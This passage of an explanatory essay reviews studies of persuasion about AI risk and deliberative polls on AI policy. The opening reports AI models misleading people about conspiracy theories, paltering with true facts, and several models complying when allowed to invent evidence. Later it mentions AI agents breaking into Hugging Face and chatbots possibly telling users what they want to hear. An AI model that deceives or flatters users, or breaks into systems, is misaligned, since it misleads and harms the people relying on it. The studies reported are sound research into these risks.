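When the AI could lie, it misled people about as effectively as it corrected them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger. But the truth had one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

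Instructing the AI to be truthful cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds and left the correcting effect almost unchanged. This was partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Even when it argued for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. Requiring a speaker to make true claims therefore gives true conclusions some advantage. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even with permission to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points.

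The truthful version still raised belief by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A fact supports a theory only to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. One theory, for example, holds that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people. Aircraft do leave long white trails, and governments have carried out secret experiments on the public, but both would be true even if nobody were spraying anything, so they should hardly change a listener's mind.

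Listeners who forget this can be badly misled by many weak facts. Suppose a speaker could find any number of suggestive true facts whether or not her theory was right. A listener who starts out thinking the theory is 10% likely to be right should stay at 10%. If the listener instead lets each fact multiply the odds by a seemingly modest 1.2, 12 facts will raise that estimate to about 50%, and 37 facts will raise it to about 99%. The restricted and unrestricted AI systems made 12 and 37 claims, respectively, in the contest with the debaters. Real people are much harder to move than this, and in the 2025 experiments each extra claim was associated with only about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But they make the same kind of error, and a speaker with more material can exploit it further.

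A reply can undo the damage, at least when the claims are false. After the experiments, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. An opponent on stage can try to rebut false claims too, but no researcher will be there to confirm that she is telling the truth.

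A debater will also find it harder to answer a list of true facts. If a speaker describes ten real incidents in which AI systems deceived their users, a fact-checker will find nothing wrong, and the opponent has to explain how many such incidents she would expect even if the systems were fairly safe. The same problem arises when a speaker answers worries about AI by listing ten past predictions of disaster that never came true.

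## What happens when people read arguments for and against AI risk?

In writing, researchers can choose whether readers see an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply. Grace and Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). They found that readers' estimates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the text included objections.

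Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written a list of arguments about AI risk for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They asked survey participants how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or substantially disempower it. The mean answer was 24% and the median was 11%. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

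In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument. The main round left them out:

| | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Kept it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, with counterarguments (40 people) | 17.5% | 52.5% | 30% |
| Main round, without them (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

In the first round, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In the main round, which did not, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The share of people who raised their estimates was nearly the same in both rounds, but the share who lowered them was more than three times as large in the first. The simplest explanation is that the counterarguments persuaded people to lower estimates they would otherwise have left unchanged.

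The comparison between rounds was informal. Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and with 40 people in the first round, each argument had only about four readers. They call the survey "small and scrappy" and say they didn't check it carefully for errors. Still, if people were equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in 80 tries.

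Lowering an estimate after reading a good objection for the first time is reasonable, though one reader of the post called the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)". But the evidence about AI was the same in both rounds, which should worry anyone who treats these shifts as learning. Grace and Young changed only how much of the dispute people saw, and that seems to have been enough to change the direction the average moved.

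### An argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

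Grace and Young took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. One reader objected that the argument was a good one about music, and that people may have rated it on that basis. That could explain the high rating, but if so, the "compelling" ratings didn't measure what the researchers wanted. Some answers were hard to interpret. For example, one person rated an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

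The 15% of people who lowered their estimates in the main round give a rough idea of how much of the movement was noise. If all of them did so because of forgetfulness or careless answers, and such errors raise estimates as often as they lower them, then about 15% also raised their estimates by accident. The arguments would then have raised the estimates of only about 5%. But some people may have lowered their estimates for a good reason, such as expecting a strong case for worry and reading a weak one.

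The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Estimates made with sliders changed much more in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same point twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

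Buttons can also exaggerate a change. Grace and Young converted each range into something like its geometric mean, which is about 2.2% for the 1–5% button and 11.2% for the 5–25% button. Someone whose belief rose from 4.9% to 5.1% would be recorded as rising nine points. If everyone had used buttons, one in seven people making that change could have produced the whole 1.3-point rise.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. Its premise was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Another reader pointed out that anyone who started above 5% and trusted the experts would lower their estimate. This may be the clearest case of learning in the survey, since people found out what a relevant group believed and moved towards it, but a campaigner who counted only upward moves would call it a failure.

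### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Communication researchers have studied for decades whether persuaders should bring up the other side's case. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also raises an objection, which it may or may not answer. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, he found that messages that answered the objection were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection without answering it were about as credible as one-sided messages but less persuasive.

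An earlier review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, ranked the three kinds of message in the same order. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with 17 messages, also found this order.

The AI Impacts survey presented counterarguments without answering them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), the list behind the survey, includes the argument that AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. The objection listed below it is that this applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The list includes no reply. A persuader following O'Keefe's findings would have added one, perhaps that few technologies have given so much power to so few people.

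O'Keefe's findings therefore predict that the first-round version would be less persuasive, and it was. But a less persuasive version doesn't usually persuade people of the opposite. The arguments alone had raised the average by only 1.3 points, so a small penalty could have made the change negative. The increase in the share of people who went down, from 15% to 52.5%, is harder to explain with a small penalty.

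The penalty is usually small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to present one side or both. The average effects were small, and the researchers concluded that persuaders can't count on them even under conditions that are supposed to make them reliable.

A better explanation may be that people in the first round read something more like a very short debate than a two-sided message in O'Keefe's sense. His persuaders mention an objection while trying to win the reader over. Grace and Young listed the objections separately, after the argument, so the sceptic spoke last and nobody answered. Chance and differences between the two groups could have made the effect look larger than it was.

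The reader who called the reversal embarrassing suggested following each counterargument with a response. That might reverse the direction again, or it might cancel the counterargument's effect and leave only the argument's. An experiment could show which by randomly assigning people to read the argument alone, the argument with a counterargument, or the argument with a counterargument and a response. But it would still measure only persuasion, and a bad response might persuade people about as well as a good one.

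### Four essays and a placebo

Longer texts had a clearer effect in an experiment by Scott Alexander. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and answer questions, and particularly encouraged people who thought AI risk was stupid to take part. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his own, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names from the essays. Seventy percent of participants said they finished their essay.

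Alexander decided in advance that his main measure would be how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the participants rated their concern both before and after reading. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reported that concern rose by half a point on average. People who had read about AI risk were significantly more concerned afterward than the placebo group, but the effects of the four essays didn't differ significantly from one another.

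He also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
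| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays emphasised different steps, so if readers were learning specific points, each essay should probably have changed answers most on the steps it covered best. Alexander found little sign of this. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their answers to every question, though he thought the data were too noisy to be sure. If he is right, the essays changed people's overall impression of the danger more than their understanding of it.

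So far, only the first question can be partly checked against events. AI has advanced much faster since 2016 than most people expected, so the small rise from 5.7 to 5.9 was probably a move in the right direction. That progress doesn't show whether people were also right to expect more hostility, which accounts for more of the case for worry.

In *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016), Alexander surveyed people again a month later and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained. The AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied kept only about a seventh of their effect, but that was measured after five to ten months. One commenter counted 3,627 responses to Alexander's first survey and 2,347 to the second. People who disliked the subject may have been less likely to come back, which would make the effect seem to last longer than it did. This dropout couldn't explain the original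 rise, because Alexander measured that within a single sitting.

Another commenter made the more serious objection that most people can tell when an essay is trying to worry them, and that fans of a popular blogger may politely agree a little more than they otherwise would. Alexander replied that half the participants hadn't given an earlier answer to adjust, and that some placebo readers seemed puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI. But as the commenter pointed out, someone can be too agreeable without remembering an earlier answer.

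The participants were also unusually familiar with the debate about AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it fairly well. Among the 38% who knew it only a little, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly more than the average rise. At the Harvard event with Nate Soares, by contrast, people who knew little changed their views much more than those who knew a lot.

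### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Melanie Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed people five headlines with short summaries about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none.

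The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who saw them rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered ratings of the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing so many makes a few false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, these ratings rose slightly, but the change could easily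 have been due to chance.

This is good evidence against Mitchell's claim as it applies to individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. A government office with a fixed budget is less able to address both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention.

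Besides concern, Hoes and Gilardi asked people about AI policies, whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they believed certain falsehoods unrelated to AI. The questions about falsehoods have known right answers, but the article's results cover only people's ratings of AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes, and their impact. The likelihood questions covered the next ten years, so by 2034 someone could compare the groups' answers with events. But a rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability, so nobody could calculate a proper Brier score from it.

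### Experts who didn't move

Short readings seem to have even less effect on people who work in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves.

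Readers' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the warnings didn't clearly shift them more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, which is closer to measuring knowledge. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like self-preservation, and 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. People who knew such ideas less well tended to be less worried, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship on the subject. A five-minute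 passage is too short to show whether familiarity or worry came first.

### Belief without a change in behaviour

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment that measured both what people believed about AI in education and what they would do. In it, 482 people received information that unrestricted AI tools can erode children's quantitative skills, and a control group of 511 did not. Both groups initially thought the tools helped those skills, but the informed group came to believe, on average, that the tools harmed them.

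Demand for the tools barely changed, but support for collective restrictions rose. Both results make sense if parents fear that their own child will fall behind classmates who keep using AI. Someone newly convinced that AI threatens humanity might similarly vote for regulation but keep using a chatbot, so unchanged behaviour wouldn't show that the belief was insincere.

### What campaigners count as success

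Many tests of AI-risk messages come from people who want the public to worry more, and the measure they choose can make a message look far more effective than it is. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short readings, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. In the AI Impacts survey, only 20% raised their estimates.

Most of that gap probably comes from how Wilson asked the question. He asked people only afterwards whether the reading had affected their concern, and offered three degrees of "more concerned" but just one "less concerned". He had no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and family. One of his readings was about experts' fears, as was the AI Impacts argument that did worst, but nobody who read Wilson's version reported being less concerned. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone whose estimate falls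 from 11% to 5% when she learns what experts think could still be more concerned if she now takes the number seriously.

An older study of 500 Americans and Dutch people did ask for probabilities before and after they saw news items or videos. *Paper Summary* explains that the researchers counted a rise as an effect and a fall as no effect. By that measure, the items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of people, depending on the item. The same method would give the main AI Impacts round a 20% success rate and leave out the 15% of people whose probabilities fell.

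Other campaign research doesn't deal with probabilities. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded focus groups' reactions to messages in July and August. The company recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and finally future catastrophes. The study didn't randomly assign participants or measure their beliefs, so we can't infer what people learned from this order, only that they liked it.

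Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* found a similar pattern in China, where a scenario about losing personal property reduced acceptance of generative AI more than scenarios about wider social losses or ethical conflicts.

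Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Their example is a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and they acknowledge that such a story can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. They consider vivid stories of present harm useful for making AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". That may be good advice for building a movement, but a campaign that followed it could win support for sensible rules while leaving people with a less accurate idea of how often chatbots contribute to a death.

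## Do deliberative polls give better-informed opinions on AI?

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public receives a balanced briefing, discusses the issue and questions experts. The organisers try to give a fairer picture than campaigners, who tend to pick the most moving stories and whose audiences rarely learn how typical those stories are. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. He directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose members worked on all the AI polls described here.

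### From the first survey to the last

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll on chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held with the lab in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would join a weekend of online discussion. About a third were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and set aside another 1,502 as a control group.

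The people invited received a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against each. The 1,545 who took part then met by video in groups of about ten. Software ran the discussions, keeping a queue of speakers and prompting people who hadn't spoken. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Afterwards the participants answered the survey again, and so did 1,108 people from the control group, who had received no briefing and joined no discussion.

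The control group matters because people's answers change even when they don't take part in the event. For example, Americans rated a proposal to let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support fell from 5.11 to 4.15 among participants and from 5.14 to 4.77 in the control group. The difference between these changes puts the event's effect at about 0.6 points, so more than a third of the participants' change had nothing to do with the event.

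An Oxford-style debate has no such comparison. Unlike a debate, a deliberative poll also has no winner, and its participants have no side to defend. They can raise their own objections, which a debate audience usually can't, and they answer dozens of questions on a scale, with a "don't know" option, instead of voting once on a motion. But the experts on the panels do have positions to defend, so a good performer could still win people over for the wrong reasons.

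The sample is less random than the definition suggests. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys, and only about 9% of those it first surveyed took part in the forum. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because 39% of the people invited to the event took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend at the event may be more open to changing their minds than people willing to complete a survey. Even so, the participants were probably more like the general public than people who buy tickets to a debate about AI.

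### What people learned about chatbots

Participants took a five-question quiz before and after the event. The table shows the average share of correct answers, along with the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives:

| Country | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Positive about AI before | Positive about AI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
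| Germany | 36% | 48% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 41% | 50% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants knew more afterwards, but not much more. They still got at least half of the questions wrong, even though the briefing contained all the answers. The largest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". By the end, only 24% of American participants could say what kind of data language models learn from, up from 20%. Where a question had a single right answer, scores tended to rise as "don't know" answers fell, and Chang and colleagues conclude that people were mostly learning things they hadn't known rather than correcting mistakes.

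The control-group comparisons cover the policy proposals but not the quiz or the question about AI's impact. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing the same quiz twice, or from a few weeks of news about AI.

Among American participants, average support changed significantly on 16 of the 36 policy proposals that Chang and colleagues compared, but it changed significantly more than in the control group on only four. The other 12 changes may still have been real effects of the event, because subtracting one noisy change from another makes a real effect harder to detect. But anyone who looked only at the participants would have credited the event with four times as many changes as the comparison supports. Across all four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about seven.

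Three of the four changes in American participants' opinions were towards more caution or better sources. Participants became less willing to let chatbots secretly use past conversations, and more in favour of letting people see and delete their chat history and of having chatbots cite only peer-reviewed science or major news outlets.

### Norway, Colorado and the industry forums

The best evidence that deliberation can increase support for AI comes from Norway. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people about three possible uses of AI by the government: deciding where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave should attend a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners should get parole. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support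 on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Use of AI | 118 participants, before and after | 89 controls, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.2 → 4.3 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Support for every use rose by almost a full point among participants but barely changed in the control group. On parole, participants went from leaning against to leaning in favour. They also reported knowing more about AI and about how officials currently make these decisions. They rated their own knowledge rather than taking a test, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence.

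The researchers invited a random sample of about 24,000 people from the whole population, which is a better starting point than a commercial panel. But fewer than 1% joined the study, and 61% of those who did had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample.

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The law covers systems that predict and decide, not the generative AI behind chatbots, so the poll had even less to do with the dispute about extinction than the forum on chatbots did.

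A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also served on the expert panels. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports similar preferences. Neither summary compares participants with a control group, so they show what people thought at the end but not how much the forum changed their views.

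### Why did people become more positive about AI?

Participants' opinions of AI improved after each of these events for which the lab has published figures. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares ten national polls held as part of Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. The share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten, with increases ranging from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the most recent, a November 2025 forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices, the share rose from 38% to 47% among 319 Americans.

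Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, attributes the 2023 rise to learning. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, she says the shift was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI and shows the value of informed discussion. Germans improved most on the quiz, by 11 points, and Brazilians least, by four, but both became about four or five points more positive. If learning explained the rise, the countries that learned most should probably have become most positive. Four countries are too few to rule the explanation out, and comparing individual participants would be a much better test.

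Newcomers also moved most at the Harvard event with Nate Soares, but there they became more worried. Greg Kestin and Soares also thought people were learning. Both shifts could be right, because someone can find chatbots useful and still expect a later system to be deadly. But people with little prior knowledge moved towards optimism at an event Meta organised and towards alarm at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That pattern is suspicious, and the simplest explanation is that newcomers move towards whichever view the material favours.

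Part of the rise may come from undecided people forming an opinion rather than from others changing theirs. One proposal at the wearables forum was that AI glasses should work out what to record but ask permission first. Support rose from 41% to 46% and opposition from 29% to 33%, while "don't know" answers fell from 15% to 4%. The average rating hardly changed. The lab gives only percentages for the question about AI's impact, so the same thing could have happened there.

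People may also have liked AI more because they had tried it. In 2023 the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys. People who find out that a chatbot is useful have learned something, but little about whether more powerful systems would be safe.

Meta had an obvious interest in the results. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside it as companies that have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. But participants didn't simply adopt views that suited Meta. At the wearables forum, opposition to glasses that choose when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for having no rules on the use of glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Meta sells AI glasses, so it is unlikely to have steered participants toward either result. Support for AI also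 rose in the Norwegian poll, which academics led.

A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in the choice of questions. The 36 proposals compared in 2023 covered matters such as whether chatbots should seem human, tell offensive jokes or have romantic relationships with users. None concerned whether companies should build more powerful AI at all. A participant whose main worry was losing control of AI had no proposal to support. Even if a briefing is true and balanced on the questions it covers, it can leave people thinking that those are the questions that matter.

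The checks on the briefing don't fully remove this problem. In 2023 the committee that vetted the material also supplied many of the experts, so if the committee overlooked an argument, the panels may have overlooked it too. Researchers could test for framing directly by having critics of the industry write a second briefing and randomly assigning half the participants to each version. If both groups became more positive, the shift would be much harder to attribute to framing.

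The rise was smaller than the fall in positive opinion between the 2023 and 2025 polls. Americans in the 2025 poll were less positive after deliberating (47%) than those in the 2023 poll were before deliberating (50%).

### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

If deliberation improves opinion, researchers can use it as a standard for judging other influences on opinion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues had people discuss policy proposals with AI models and found that participants' opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. People who disagree about chatbots or taxes can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right, as long as they agree that briefing, discussion and questions to experts are a fair way to change someone's mind.

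But 36 of the 65 proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum. If the choice of briefing materials or Meta's framing pushed opinion there, an AI model that pushed people the same way would look good simply because it matched that shift. One of the six models Hewitt and colleagues tested was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, though its effects were very similar to those of the other five.

Many of the opinion changes at the 2023 forum were no larger than the control group's, so the standard may consist partly of ordinary drift between two surveys. If so, the people who talked to a chatbot about travel should have drifted the same way. Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence that they did, which suggests that the match between chatbots and deliberation was real. The match could still come from a shared source, because a language model trained on the same reports that briefing writers read will probably produce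 many of the same points, including any mistaken ones.

Deliberation also reduced the spread of opinions slightly, while the spread grew slightly after conversations with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which a stranger with opposing views is less likely to do. They haven't confirmed this, and the increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the control group.

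They also don't recommend training models to match the polls. A model might give someone better information than the poll did and move her opinion in the opposite direction, and training it to match the polls would penalize that.

### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

The best-known objection to deliberation is group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this in Colorado in 2005 with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They had small groups from Boulder, a liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with one another afterwards. The changes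 also appeared in people's private answers.

If a question has a single right answer and two cities move apart on it after the same exercise, at least one of them must be moving away from the truth. They move apart because in a group that leans one way, most of what people hear favours that side, and members who want to fit in may not mention opposing arguments.

Fishkin replies that the Colorado groups lacked the features that make a deliberative poll work. Sunstein and his colleagues grouped people by city, gave them no balanced briefing or panel of competing experts, and asked them to try to reach a joint decision. In a deliberative poll, organisers assign a varied sample to groups at random, moderators keep anyone from dominating, and participants give their final opinions in a confidential survey without having to agree.

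The reply is good, but mixing people at random doesn't produce balanced groups if most of the public already agrees. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If organisers drew groups of ten at random, about nine groups in ten would have a worried majority. Most of the arguments for the other side would have to come from the briefing and the experts.

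Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured how the spread of opinions changed at two of Meta's forums. After the 2023 forum on chatbots, participants' opinions were closer together on 40 of 44 questions. After a much larger forum on virtual worlds in 2022, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, opinions were closer together on 43 of 71 questions and further apart on 28. The control groups moved closer together on nearly every question. So deliberation doesn't reliably polarise people or bring them together. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 earlier papers, in which results were split roughly evenly between increases and decreases in polarisation.

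### Who changed places with whom

Goyal and colleagues argue that the spread of opinions misses important information about how each person's opinion changed. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, and after a discussion the ratings are 3, 4, 5 and 6. The spread is the same whether most of them moved a little towards the middle or the person who started at 2 ended at 6 because of a good argument.

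Goyal and colleagues compared the order of every pair of participants' answers before and after the event. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that stayed in the same order minus the share that swapped. It is 1 if nobody changes places and about 0 if the second set of answers is unrelated to the first. They call a lower tau "opinion mixing". In 2023 the typical tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, and it was lower for participants on 41 of the 44 questions.

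The difference is consistent but small. A tau of 0.327 means that 34% of pairs swapped places, and a tau of 0.385 means 31% did. Most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The extra mixing could mean that people seriously reconsidered their views, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but confusion would have the same effect. Opinion mixing would be highest if a briefing left everyone so baffled that they answered at random.

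They looked for the causes of opinion change in a third event, in 2021, where 617 participants from 38 US colleges discussed political reform, the climate and the economy in 116 groups. A language model rated whether each of 6,232 statements opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). In groups where the average rating was half a point higher, support for a proposal typically rose 0.8 points more on the ten-point scale. People who said nothing about a proposal moved in the same direction, though less.

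Opinions that depend on which group someone happened to join are a concern, because the proposal's merits were the same in every group. But the groups differed by chance, so their errors should partly cancel out when researchers average over a whole sample. Discussion also may not have caused the changes in opinion. If the briefing had already persuaded people in one group, they would have both spoken in favour and changed their answers.

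The link was stronger in groups where speakers gave more reasons for their views, but introducing new ideas made no clear difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. However, the language model checked for "examples or anecdotes" when it rated how well speakers justified their views. An anecdote can be vivid and unrepresentative, so a high rating may reflect something closer to the campaigners' stories than to good reasoning.

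### Was it the briefing or the discussion?

Participants in Meta's forums received a briefing, talked to each other and heard experts, while the control group did none of these. The comparison therefore can't show which part changed participants' opinions. If most of the change comes from the briefing, organisers could achieve nearly as much by just sending people the briefing, and any bias in it would carry through to the result.

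Fishkin and several colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of the briefing in a 2002 deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. All participants received the same briefing on two local issues, whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share some of their tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and everyone answered a survey in between, when each half had discussed only one issue. Discussion changed people's opinions on tax sharing, which few had thought about before, but had little effect on their opinions about the airport, which locals had long argued about.

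Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's study of a citizens' jury in Australia suggested that information changed jurors' views more than discussion did. The jury was considering what to do about a controversial road through a rainforest. Most of the change in the jurors' views came while they were visiting the site, reading and listening to witnesses, and much less came during the formal discussion afterwards. The study is weak evidence for a general rule because it had only a dozen jurors and no control group. The jurors could also chat informally from the beginning, so discussion may have caused some of the early change.

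If the New Haven result applies to AI risk, discussion should change opinions more than it does in familiar political disputes, because many people haven't thought much about AI risk. It would then be important to balance the discussion groups as well as the briefing. Nobody knows whether discussion would make opinions more accurate, since none of these experiments tested whether people's new opinions were closer to the truth.

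### What should a citizens' assembly on AI decide?

A citizens' assembly also selects its members at random, but they usually meet over weeks or months and write recommendations together. People who must agree on a text have more reason to conform than people filling in a private survey, so the Colorado results are more worrying for assemblies than for deliberative polls.

Xiyue (2026), who supports assemblies, argues for limiting their role in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. In Xiyue's view, assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because that takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. They also should not choose the response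 to an emergency as it unfolds, though they could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

This division fits the evidence fairly well. Deliberation has produced modest gains on factual quizzes, but nothing in these polls suggests that it could make the public good judges of a technical failure. Deciding how much risk is worth taking, however, depends on values, and experts have no special authority over what other people should value.

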